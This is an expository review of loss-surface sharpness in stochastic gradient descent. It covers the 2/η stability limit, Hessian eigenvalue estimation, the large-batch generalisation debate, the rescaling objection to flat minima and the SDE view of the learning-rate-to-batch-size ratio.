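# Sharpness of minima and step-size limits in stochastic gradient descent

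## Curvature, step size and the stability limit

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard procedure for training neural networks. It changes a network's weights in many small steps, each based on the network's errors on a handful of training examples. The learning rate scales how far the weights move in each step, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each step. Since about 2016, researchers have found that large learning rates and small batches lead to weights around which the error changes gently. Many people suspect that networks with such weights also do better on new data, but that has been much harder to establish.

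### The loss and the update

Write w for the list of all the weights in a network, which may hold a thousand numbers or several billion. For training example i, a loss function ℓ_i(w) gives a number that is large when the network's answer is far from the right one. The training loss is the average over all N examples:

L(w) = (1/N) · [ℓ_1(w) + ℓ_2(w) + … + ℓ_N(w)]

It helps to picture L as a landscape, with the loss as height and one horizontal axis for every weight. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction of steepest ascent, so gradient descent moves the other way, by an amount that the learning rate η (also known as the step size) scales:

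w ← w − η ∇L(w)

This is full-batch gradient descent, and with a million training images every step needs a million separate gradients. SGD takes a random mini-batch B of S examples instead and uses their average:

w ← w − (η/S) · [sum of ∇ℓ_i(w) over the examples i in B]

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) report in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* that batch sizes of 32 to 512 are typical. The mini-batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, but any single one has a random error that grows as S shrinks. Most of the theory starts from the noiseless case, S = N, because the step-size limit is then exact and can be derived in a few lines.

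### The limit for a single weight

Take a network with one weight x, close to a minimum at x*. Near the minimum the loss looks like a parabola,

f(x) = ½ λ (x − x*)² + c

where λ is the second derivative, or curvature: the larger it is, the narrower the valley. The slope at x is λ(x − x*), so one step of gradient descent takes x to x − ηλ(x − x*). Subtract x* from both sides, write d for the distance x − x*, and the whole process becomes

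d_new = (1 − ηλ) · d

Each step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps the distance is (1 − ηλ)^t times its initial value.

- If η is below 1/λ, the multiplier lies between 0 and 1. The weight approaches the minimum from one side and never crosses it. With λ = 20 and η = 0.02 the multiplier is 0.6.
- If η lies between 1/λ and 2/λ, the multiplier is negative but smaller than 1 in size. Every step overshoots and lands on the opposite wall of the valley, though closer to the bottom than before.
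- If η is above 2/λ, the multiplier is below −1. Every step lands higher on the opposite wall, where the slope is steeper, so the next step is longer still. The weight diverges.

At the boundaries, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step when η = 1/λ and bounces forever between two points of equal height when η = 2/λ. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, a 2018 review, describes the same cases, following *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998).

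Overshooting is easy to miss in practice because the loss can fall smoothly while the weights jump from one side of the minimum to the other. The height above the minimum is ½λd², so each step multiplies it by (1 − ηλ)², which is below 1 for every positive step size below 2/λ. *Convexity of Optimization Curves* (2025) proves that, on a quadratic with non-negative curvature in any number of dimensions, the loss never rises at any step size up to the limit, and each drop is no bigger than the one before. Detecting the jumps therefore requires looking at the path of the weights.

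### Many weights and the Hessian

With many weights there is a second derivative for every pair of them. The Hessian H is the matrix that holds these numbers: its entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂w_i∂w_j. To second order, a small move v changes the loss by

L(w + v) − L(w) ≈ ∇L(w)·v + ½ vᵀHv

and the last term is the curvature's contribution. Since H is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions q for which Hq = λq for some number λ, the eigenvalue. Along such a direction the loss curves with second derivative λ. In two dimensions the contour lines around a minimum are ellipses, the eigenvectors are their axes, and the ellipse is narrowest along the axis with the largest eigenvalue.

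Eigenvalues are negative in directions where the loss surface curves downwards. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, found large negative eigenvalues at the start of training that vanished within the first one per cent of steps. Earlier work on small networks had found nearly all eigenvalues close to zero and a few much larger positive ones, roughly one fewer than the number of classes. These large positive eigenvalues determine the stability limit.

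On a quadratic surface the one-weight calculation carries over direction by direction. The gradient there is H(w − w*), so a step multiplies the displacement w − w* by the matrix I − ηH, which has the same eigenvectors as H. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, put it this way: in the coordinate system of the eigenvectors, each coordinate evolves separately. Each has its own multiplier, 1 − ηλ_i, but all of them share one η. When every eigenvalue is positive, gradient descent converges only if η is below 2/λ_i for all of them, and the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, sets the tightest condition:

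η < 2/λ_max, or equivalently λ_max < 2/η

This report follows Cohen and colleagues in using "sharpness" only for λ_max of the training loss Hessian, although other authors use the word for other measures of flatness. The stability threshold is 2/η.

The example is a quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1, so the limit on η is 2/20 = 0.1. The table shows a run that starts at distance 1 from the minimum along each axis, with a loss of 10.5.

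| Step size η | Threshold 2/η | Multiplier, sharp axis | Multiplier, flat axis | Loss after 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.09 | 22.2 | −0.8 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 0.11 | 18.2 | −1.2 | 0.89 | 383 |

The larger step size makes progress along the flat axis slightly faster, but the run diverges along the sharp axis. It would diverge even if it started almost exactly on the valley floor, because a displacement of one millionth along the sharp axis, growing by a factor of 1.2 per step, reaches 1 after 76 steps.

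Very small steps avoid this but make slow progress along the flat axis. For eigenvalues of 20 and 1, the best compromise is η = 2/(20 + 1) ≈ 0.095, which makes both multipliers about 0.905 in size. This step size is within five per cent of 0.1, the limit above which the run diverges. In general, the time to converge grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, so anyone who tunes η for speed when that ratio is large will end up close to the limit.

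LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter (1992), in *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors*, used this theory to choose learning rates. They recommended 1/λ_max as safe and close enough to the best rate, and tested it with SGD on two networks that read handwritten digits, one with 1,278 free weights and one with 23,860. Depending on the initial weights, λ_max was between 80 and 250 for the smaller network and between 250 and 400 for the larger. The predicted learning rate was very close to the best one over the first five passes through the data. So the quadratic approximation is a decent guide to real networks, at least early in training.

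LeCun and colleagues measured the curvature and then picked the step size. Work from the late 2010s onward fixes η instead and uses the same inequality to study which parts of the loss landscape training can stay in. On a true quadratic, the curvature is the same everywhere, so moving to another region makes no difference. A network's loss has a different Hessian at every point, so there may be flatter regions to move to. The threshold then applies to the local quadratic approximation, on which gradient descent would diverge wherever sharpness exceeds 2/η. The derivation doesn't cover the actual loss surface, and in experiments with full-batch training, sharpness mostly hovers around 2/η without training diverging.

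The threshold of 2/η applies to plain gradient descent. Polyak momentum, a common variant, adds a fraction β of the previous move to each new one. Cohen and colleagues give its threshold as (2 + 2β)/η, which is 3.8/η at the usual β = 0.9. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, lowers the threshold for plain gradient descent from 2/η to 2/η − γ, where γ is the strength of the decay. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*.

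### Estimating sharpness in a large network

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 23 million weights, so its Hessian H has about 5 × 10¹⁴ entries, too many to store in practice. The top eigenvalues can be computed using only products of H with a vector v, which take little computation. One way to approximate Hv is to compute the gradient at w and again at a nearby point w + αv, subtract, and divide by α. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to compute Hv exactly with about as much computation as one gradient. Modern software does this by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with v, and differentiating the result.

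LeCun and colleagues used these products in the power method, which starts from a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by H and rescales it to length 1. Each multiplication scales the component along every eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so with eigenvalues 20 and 1, the ratio of the sharp component to the flat one grows 8,000-fold in three rounds. The vector turns towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value, and its length before rescaling approaches that absolute value. About ten rounds usually gave a good estimate. For the smaller digit network, they could also compute the whole Hessian from 300 examples, and the two results differed by less than one per cent.

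The power method throws away every vector except the last. The Lanczos method, which Lanczos published in 1950, in *An Iteration Method for the Solution of the Eigenvalue Problem*, keeps them all and so gets more out of each product. It runs as follows:

1. Pick a random unit vector q_1 and compute Hq_1.
2. Remove from the result whatever lies along q_1 and rescale what remains to length 1. This is q_2.
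3. Compute Hq_2, remove the parts along q_1 and q_2, rescale to get q_3, and continue for m steps.
4. Collect the overlaps q_iᵀHq_j in a small m-by-m matrix T and compute its eigenvalues, which takes almost no time.

Because H is symmetric, Hq_k can have non-zero components only along q_k and its two neighbours, so T has non-zero entries only on its diagonal and right beside it. The largest eigenvalues of T converge quickly to those of H, and combining the q vectors gives the matching eigenvectors, which are the sharpest directions. *Efficient Computation of Hessian Matrices in TensorFlow* (2019) notes that the number of steps is usually orders of magnitude smaller than the number of weights. Ghorbani and colleagues took 90 steps to estimate the whole distribution of eigenvalues, not just the largest ones. For a network with 15,910 weights, the distribution estimated by their method was almost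 identical to the exact one.

The computation is still slow on a full dataset. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs, one run from one random start took Ghorbani and colleagues about half as long as training the network. Most researchers therefore compute the Hessian-vector products on a subset of the data. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports estimates for ResNet-50 from 128 images, with each product taking about five seconds on an ordinary processor. Sharpness estimated from small random subsets is too high on average, because the largest eigenvalue of an average of matrices is never more than the average of their largest eigenvalues.

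Even iterative estimates of λ_max are impractical for large language models. According to Kalra and colleagues, the fast attention code in these models often lacks second derivatives, the estimates can take hundreds of iterations, and most studies had stopped at around 10 million weights. They instead measure "critical sharpness", 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. Finding η_c takes five or six evaluations of the loss, and they applied the method to models with up to 7 billion weights. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic, critical sharpness is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of the gradient along each eigenvector, so it never exceeds λ_max and may be much smaller. In the example with eigenvalues 20 and 1, critical sharpness is 10.5 at a point where the gradient has equal components along both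 axes.

### Generalisation, and two claims to keep apart

All of this concerns only the training set. A network is useful for what it does on new examples, and the usual measure is the generalisation gap. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur et al., 2019) defines it as the error rate over the distribution the data come from, minus the error rate on the training set. In practice, the error rate over the distribution is estimated on a held-out test set.

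Keskar and colleagues use "generalisation gap" to mean the loss in test accuracy when large batches replace small ones, whereas the term usually means the difference between training and test accuracy. One of their networks, trained with small batches on the image dataset CIFAR-10, reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on the training data and 80.0 per cent on the test data, a gap of about 20 points in the usual sense. With large batches, test accuracy was 77.3 per cent, so the gap in their sense is under 3 points. The rest of this report uses the usual sense.

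Writers on flat minima often treat two claims as one. The first is that, for a given step size η (and, for SGD, a given batch size), training cannot remain in regions where the loss curves too strongly. This claim is about optimisation, so researchers can test it with the training set alone, and on a quadratic it is a theorem. The second is that low sharpness brings good generalisation, as when Keskar and colleagues write that "sharp minima lead to poorer generalization". The derivation of the 2/η limit does not support this second claim. Cohen and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not claim any connection between λ_max and generalisation, and Kalra and colleagues describe the evidence for one as mixed.

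The ordinary Hessian depends on how the network is parameterised, as *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) notes, so two sets of weights that compute the same function can have different sharpness. This does not affect the claim about step size, because gradient descent runs in one particular parameterisation and the curvature in that parameterisation decides whether it diverges. It is a problem for the claim about generalisation, because two networks that compute the same function make the same errors on new data, whatever their sharpness.

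## Flat minima, large batches and the rescaling objection, 1997–2017

The claim that flat minima generalise better dates from the 1990s, when the networks studied had about a hundred weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) argued for it in *Flat Minima* by counting the bits needed to write down the weights.

### Why a flat minimum needs fewer bits

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. Approximate weights are enough to describe a network there, whereas at a sharp minimum every weight needs many decimal places because a small rounding error ruins the fit.

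To turn this into a number, let Δ be the distance a weight w can move in either direction without changing the network's outputs noticeably. The sender encodes w as follows:

1. Start with the interval of allowed values, which was −30 to 30 in most of their experiments.
2. Cut the interval in half, keep the half that contains w, and write down 1 or 0 to record which half it was.
3. Repeat until the interval lies entirely between w − Δ and w + Δ.

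If Δ is 1, this takes at most 6 bits, and if Δ is 0.001, it takes at most 16. Each halving of the tolerance costs one more bit, so a network with n weights costs, up to a constant,

B = −(log₂ Δ_1 + log₂ Δ_2 + … + log₂ Δ_n)

The tolerances are half the side lengths of a box around the solution, so the weights take fewer bits to describe when the box has a larger volume. If each of 1,000 weights tolerates twice as much error, the description is 1,000 bits shorter.

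The minimum description length principle holds that the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the description of the model itself. When two minima fit the training set equally well, the data take about as long to describe with either one, so the minimum with the larger box has the shorter total description. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber conclude that it should overfit less, meaning that it should pick up fewer accidents of the training set.

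In that last step, they assume that real problems tend to have simple solutions. They concede that if all target functions were equally likely, no algorithm could be expected to do better than one that simply reduces training error. Modern networks have so many weights that they do not look simple, but *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that deep networks compress their training data even when the bits needed to encode the weights are counted.

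Their algorithm, flat minimum search, adds a multiple of B to the training error and runs gradient descent on the sum. In one test, networks learned to classify noisy points in a plane from 200 examples, and no method could get below 9.27 per cent errors. Ten networks with ordinary training were 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and ten trained with flat minimum search were 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. Another test was to predict the German stock index. On weekly data, flat minimum search scored 21.3, against 13.0 for weight decay and 8.1 for ordinary training. On quarterly data it was level with weight decay, at 43.6 against 43.5. The weekly test set had 100 points, so this is weak evidence.

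They also considered training normally from several random starting points and keeping the flattest result, which would have taken less computation. They rejected this method because ordinary training "runs away from" flat ranges in weight space. In 1997, then, researchers who wanted flat minima had to add flatness to the objective. Nearly twenty years later, Keskar and colleagues proposed that SGD finds flat minima without this addition, provided the batches are small.

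### Small and large batches compared

Keskar and colleagues studied large batches because several processors can share the work, which speeds up training. But practitioners had noticed that large batches gave worse test accuracy. The team trained each of six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. A tenth is 6,000 examples for MNIST (handwritten digits), about 72,000 for TIMIT (speech) and 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, and trained until the loss stopped improving. They ran each configuration five times from different starting points.

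Computing Hessian eigenvalues was too expensive, so they looked for the worst loss in a small box around the solution:

box sharpness = 100 × [max L(w + v) − L(w)] / [1 + L(w)]

The maximum is over all moves v that change each weight w_i by at most ε(|w_i| + 1). With ε = 0.001, a weight of 0 can move by up to 0.001 and a weight of 1 by up to 0.002. The search for the maximum used only ten iterations of a standard optimiser, so the true values may be higher. When ε is small enough, the measure is related to λ_max. The table gives average results for ε = 0.001.

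| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch 256 (%) | Test accuracy, large batch (%) | Box sharpness, batch 256 | Box sharpness, large batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.23 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02 | 59.45 | 1.39 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04 | 77.26 | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.68 | 925 |
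| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58 | 46.45 | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08 | 57.81 | 12.8 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98 per cent in every case. A box sharpness of 205 on MNIST means that the loss rose by about 2 somewhere in the box, which brings it close to the 2.3 of a network that gives all ten digits equal probability. The box is narrow along each weight, but this network has about 1.5 million weights, so the corners of the box are at least 1.2 away from the centre. When Keskar and colleagues searched only random 100-dimensional slices, the sharpness values were lower, but the large-batch solutions were still sharper than the small-batch ones in all six cases. The loss was steep only in a small subspace, about 5 per cent of the dimensions, and relatively flat in most other directions.

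They also plotted the loss along the straight line through a small-batch and a large-batch solution, extended on both sides:

L((1 − t) · w_small + t · w_large), for t from −1 to 2

The valley around the large-batch solution (t = 1) was much narrower than the one around the small-batch solution (t = 0). The same difference appeared along a curved path between the two solutions.

Three further experiments looked at how training reaches these solutions. In the first, test accuracy dropped sharply when the batch size rose above about 500 examples for the shallow CIFAR-10 network and about 15,000 for the TIMIT one. In the second, the small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times as far from the starting weights as the large-batch ones. In the third, the researchers trained with batches of 256 for 100 epochs (passes through the data), saved the weights after each epoch, and continued from each saved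 point with large batches. Runs that switched early ended in sharp minima with poor accuracy, while those that switched after enough small-batch epochs ended in flatter minima with good accuracy.

Their explanation is that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow valleys but not out of wide ones. With large batches, the noise is too weak to do this, and training settles in a sharp minimum near the starting point. The warm-start experiment fits this explanation well. They had no proof and listed finding one as an open question.

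### What a correlation across batch sizes can show

In these comparisons the researchers varied the batch size, and both sharpness and test accuracy changed. This is good evidence that batch size affects both, but much weaker evidence that sharpness causes the loss of accuracy, because anything else that depends on batch size would also correlate with accuracy. For example, larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch. On CIFAR-10, one epoch is about 195 updates at batch size 256 and 10 at batch size 5,000.

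The rise in sharpness doesn't match the drop in accuracy well across networks either. On MNIST, box sharpness rose more than 160-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. For the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose about ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points. This is only suggestive, because MNIST accuracy has little room to fall and the networks differ in many ways.

A better test is to change something else and see whether sharpness and accuracy still move together. In an appendix, Keskar and colleagues trained the four image networks on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted pictures. Large batches now nearly matched small ones in accuracy on two networks (82.5 against 83.6 per cent, and 53.0 against 54.6) and beat them on the other two (90.3 against 89.8, and 65.9 against 63.1). The large-batch minima were flatter than before but still sharp, with box sharpness between 104 and 469.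 Keskar and colleagues took this to mean that augmenting the data was an incomplete remedy. It is also evidence that a network can be in a minimum that is sharp by this measure and lose little or no accuracy.

Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, finds that sharpness still correlates with the generalisation gap on two networks as the batch size varies. He warns that raw Hessian statistics depend on the choice of coordinates when comparing different optimisers.

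### Longer training and larger steps

If something other than the batch size itself caused the accuracy loss, better training settings should remove it. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) tested this in *Train longer, generalize better*. They used SGD with momentum at batch sizes of 128 and 4,096, and made three cumulative changes.

The first change was a larger learning rate. The random part of an SGD step has a covariance roughly proportional to η²/S, so multiplying η by the square root of the increase in S, here √32 or about 5.7, keeps the covariance constant. The second change was to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals using their mean and spread over the current batch. Hoffer and colleagues computed these statistics over small "ghost" batches of 128 within the large one. Finally, they trained for 32 times as many epochs, so that the large-batch run made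 as many updates as the small-batch run. The table shows validation accuracy in per cent.

| Network and data | Batch 128 | Batch 4,096 | + larger learning rate | + ghost batches | + equal number of updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80 | 83.95 | 86.15 | 86.4 | 88.20 |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83 | 86.10 | 89.30 | 90.50 | 93.07 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 91.50 | 93.03 |
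| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25 | 51.50 | 57.38 | 57.5 | 63.20 |

Keskar and colleagues designed the shallow networks themselves. Adjusting the learning rate alone recovers roughly half the lost accuracy, and training with large batches for as many updates as with small ones gives slightly higher accuracy than small batches. Hoffer and colleagues conclude that large batches have no inherent generalisation problem. Matching the number of updates means processing 32 times as much data, so their remedy explains the accuracy loss but doesn't show that large batches save time.

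Keskar and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving, but that seems not to have been long enough. Hoffer and colleagues found that extra steps in the early phase of training, when the learning rate is high, improved the final accuracy even when neither training nor validation error visibly changed, so a rule that stops at a plateau would miss the benefit. They also found that the distance from the starting weights grows with the logarithm of the number of updates. If a minimum of width d lies about a distance d away, reaching it therefore takes a number of updates exponential in d. They keep the idea that flat minima generalise better, at least as a working assumption, and attribute the worse generalisation of large-batch runs to stopping before reaching such minima.

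In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), Goyal, Dollár and colleagues showed that extra updates aren't always necessary. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs whatever the batch size, so going from 256 images to 8,192 cut the number of updates from about 450,000 to about 14,000. To compensate, they multiplied the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. They reasoned that if the gradient barely changes over k small steps with learning rate η, the sum of those steps is nearly the same as one step with learning rate kη on all k batches together. This assumption fails at the start of training, when the weights change quickly, so they raised the learning rate gradually from 0.1 to its full value over the first five epochs.

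| Batch size | Learning rate | Warm-up | Validation error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 0.1 | none | 23.60 |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | none | 41.67 |
| 8,192 | 0.1 × √32 | gradual | 26.22 |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | none | 24.84 |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | gradual | 23.74 |

The difference between the first and last rows is about the size of the variation between runs. The training error curves also matched after the first 20 epochs or so. Without warm-up, or with batches of 16,000 or more, both training and validation error were worse. Goyal and colleagues therefore describe the trouble with large batches on ImageNet as a difficulty in optimisation. The square-root rule did badly here, although it had helped Hoffer and colleagues, who report that the linear rule works less well on CIFAR-10.

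The linear rule keeps the ratio η/S constant, and over the following year that ratio became central to a theory of SGD noise. The rule also affects the stability limit, because a learning rate 32 times as high lowers the full-batch threshold 32-fold. If this roughly holds for batches of 8,192, a run with the scaled learning rate can't stay in some sharp regions where a large-batch run with the old rate could. Goyal and colleagues didn't measure curvature, but the rule did break down as the learning rate grew. Error rose with batches above 8,192 images, and training diverged beyond about 65,000.

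Researchers still dispute whether tuning removes the whole effect. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, trained 168,160 models across 35 workloads. They found no evidence that larger batches hurt performance on new data, and attributed most of the disagreement in the literature to differences in tuning and computing budgets. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also tuned carefully, but found that very large batches did substantially worse on test data even with the same number of updates and lower training loss. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), a small CIFAR-10 network reached 85.5 per cent test accuracy with batches of 32 and 83.3 per cent with batches of 2,048, even though the learning rate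 rose with the batch size and both runs fitted the training data perfectly.

Adam, which Keskar and colleagues used, may be a special case. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that large-batch Adam overfits noise in two-layer convolutional networks, but notes that some modern vision networks do well with large batches. On balance, most of the drop in test accuracy reported in 2016 came from training settings, and a smaller drop remains in some set-ups with very large batches.

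### The same function at any sharpness

The replies so far question whether large batches must generalise badly. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, questioned whether sharpness can explain generalisation at all. Their argument uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. For any positive α, multiplying the input by α multiplies the output by α. A network with two layers of weights, θ_1 and θ_2, computes

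f(x) = θ_2 · max(0, θ_1 · x)

Multiply θ_1 by α and divide θ_2 by α, and the two changes cancel. The network gives the same output for every input, so its test accuracy is exactly the same. The Hessian at a minimum does change. Split it into four blocks, with H_11 for pairs of weights in the first layer, H_22 for pairs in the second, and H_12 and H_21 for mixed pairs. After rescaling,

- H_11 becomes H_11/α²,
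- H_22 becomes α² · H_22,
- H_12 and H_21 stay the same.

First-layer weights that are α times as large must move α times as far to have the same effect, so the valley is α times as wide in those directions, which divides the second derivative by α². The opposite happens in the second layer.

The smallest case has one weight a in the first layer, one weight b in the second, and a single training example with input 1 and target 1. For positive a, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every point with ab = 1 is a minimum with zero loss and computes the same function, max(0, x). The Hessian at such a point has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries 1, so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The table starts from a = b = 1 and rescales by α.

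| α | a | b | Hessian entry for a | Hessian entry for b | λ_max | Stability limit on η |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 9 | 9.11 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 | 0.02 |

Dinh and colleagues prove more generally that, for any minimum with a non-zero Hessian in such a network, there is another minimum that computes the same function and has an arbitrarily large λ_max. In deeper networks, rescaling several layers can make many eigenvalues large at once, so counting the sharp directions doesn't avoid the problem.

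Other measures of flatness fail too. If flatness means the volume of the connected region with nearly constant loss, every minimum of these networks is infinitely flat, because the region stretches along the whole curve of rescaled copies. The bit count B in *Flat Minima* uses a finite box, but rescaling a ReLU network changes it as well. The tolerances grow by α in the first layer and shrink by α in the second, so with 1,000 more weights in the first layer than in the second, α = 2 saves 1,000 bits and changes nothing about the function. (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used smooth, bounded units, which don't have this exact symmetry, and they capped the size of the weights.)

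The box sharpness of Keskar and colleagues is vulnerable for a different reason. If the first layer is shrunk until all its weights are smaller than ε, the box contains a point where they are all zero. The network's output is constant there, so the loss is at least as high as that of the best constant answer. Using only this rescaling, Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar counterexample for the version that searches random slices. That version also failed when they allowed other ways of writing the weights, such as weight normalisation, which stores a weight vector's length separately from its direction.

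Raw curvature therefore depends on how the learned function is parameterised, so no theorem can show that a large λ_max by itself implies poor generalisation. Any explanation based on flatness has to specify a parameterisation or use a measure that rescaling does not change, as many later researchers have tried to do.

Sharpness may still be informative about the networks people actually train, because Dinh and colleagues construct their sharp minima by hand and SGD may never get near them. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so a run that starts with weights of similar size ends with weights of similar size. With η = 0.1 the stability threshold is 20, and gradient descent can settle only at minima where a is between about 0.22 and 4.5. The minimum at a = 10 computes the same function but is outside this range. Dinh and colleagues accept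 that, among the minima standard training finds, the ones that generalise well tend to be flatter.

Differences in weight scale also arise in ordinary training, however, and can distort comparisons between batch sizes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, repeated the straight-line plot with a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 and batches of 128 and 8,192. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp, as in 2016. With weight decay, the small-batch solution looked sharp and the large-batch one wide, yet small batches still gave better test accuracy. The small-batch run makes 64 times as many updates per epoch, so weight decay shrinks its weights more, and a move of fixed length disturbs small weights more than large ones. When Li and colleagues scaled the plotted directions to match the size of the weights,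 the large-batch minima were again sharper, but by much less than the original plots suggested.

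## The ratio of learning rate to batch size, 2017–2018

Goyal and colleagues justified scaling the learning rate with the batch size by an argument about the average step, which leaves out the noise. In *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017), Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues include the noise. They argue that while steps are small, the learning rate η and batch size S affect the path of SGD only through their ratio η/S, and that a higher ratio leads to wider minima. The three factors are η, S and the gradient covariance C.

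### From SGD to a differential equation

Let g be the full gradient at the current weights and g_i the gradient for training example i. C is the covariance matrix of the g_i. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each component, and its other entries measure how pairs of components vary together.

1. Averaging the g_i of S independently drawn examples divides the covariance by S, so the error in the mini-batch gradient has mean zero and covariance C/S. (This holds when the batch is a small part of the dataset.)
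2. If S is reasonably large, the central limit theorem makes this error roughly Gaussian. The update becomes w ← w − ηg + (η/√S)·ε, where ε is Gaussian with covariance C.
3. Let each update take an amount of time η. Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, spreads by √η in that time. Write η/√S as √η · √(η/S), so that the first factor is the spread of Brownian motion over one step and the second is the strength of the noise.
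4. The update is then one step of a numerical solution to the stochastic differential equation

dw = −g(w) dt + √(η/S) · R(w) dW

where W is Brownian motion and R is a matrix with RRᵀ = C. The batch size appears only in η/S. The learning rate has one other role, as the time step of the numerical solution, and a small enough time step makes little difference to the result.

For example, one update with η = 0.2 and S = 100 moves the weights by −0.2g and adds noise with covariance 0.2²·C/100 = 0.0004·C. Two updates with η = 0.1 and S = 50 move them by about the same amount and add noise with total covariance 2 × 0.1²·C/50 = 0.0004·C. Both use 100 examples, so the two training curves should match when plotted against epochs. Under the square-root rule of Hoffer and colleagues, the learning rate for S = 100 would be 0.14, and the noise over those 100 examples would have half the covariance.

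*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves that equations of this kind approximate SGD in the weak sense, meaning that averages over many runs agree, though individual paths may not. The guarantee is for small learning rates, where it is not very informative, because the equation with no noise at all is also a first-order approximation of SGD as η shrinks (Ankirchner and Perko, 2024). How well the equation approximates SGD at the learning rates people use therefore has to be tested by experiment.

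### The expected loss in a quadratic valley

Jastrzębski and colleagues connect the ratio to width using the trace of the Hessian, Tr(H), the sum of its eigenvalues. A lower trace means a wider minimum. They assume that training has reached a region where the loss is quadratic with a minimum of zero, and that C = H.

The noise then has the same eigenvectors as the Hessian, and the equation separates into one equation per eigenvector. For the displacement z along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ,

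dz = −λz dt + √(ηλ/S) dW

The first term pulls z back towards the minimum and the second keeps knocking it away. The average of z² changes at the rate −2λ·E(z²) + ηλ/S. It settles where the two terms cancel, at E(z²) = η/(2S). The eigenvalue has dropped out, because a sharper direction has a stronger pull and, by assumption, proportionally stronger noise. The loss is half the sum of λz² over all directions, so

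E(L) = ½ · η/(2S) · Tr(H) = (η/4S) · Tr(H)

With η = 0.1, S = 50 and a trace of 100, the expected loss is 0.1/200 × 100 = 0.05. If a second run with η = 0.2 and the same S ends at the same loss, its trace must be 50. But the formula also allows the second run to have a trace of 100 and a loss of 0.1. It describes a trade-off between loss and width, and doesn't by itself imply that SGD moves to wider minima when the ratio rises.

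A separate argument in the same paper does concern the choice between minima. Suppose that the noise is equally strong in all directions, with C = σ²I, and that training runs for an extremely long time. The probability of finding the weights at a given point is then proportional to exp(−2L/T), where T = ησ²/S acts like a temperature. (The paper prints a different constant in the exponent, which doesn't affect the argument.) Take a network with one weight and two valleys, a wide one with curvature 1 and a sharp one with curvature 100 that is deeper by 0.01. Width favours the wide valley by a factor of √100 = 10, and depth favours the sharp one by a factor of exp(0.02/T). The second factor shrinks as T rises, so more noise makes the wide valley relatively more likely. At T = 0.002 the sharp valley is about 2,200 times as likely as the wide one, but at T = 0.01 the wide valley is slightly more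 likely, by 1.35 to 1.

Jastrzębski and colleagues say that these assumptions are too restrictive to apply directly to real networks. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) likewise limits the temperature picture to special cases, such as noise of roughly equal strength in every direction.

### When the gradient covariance matches the Hessian

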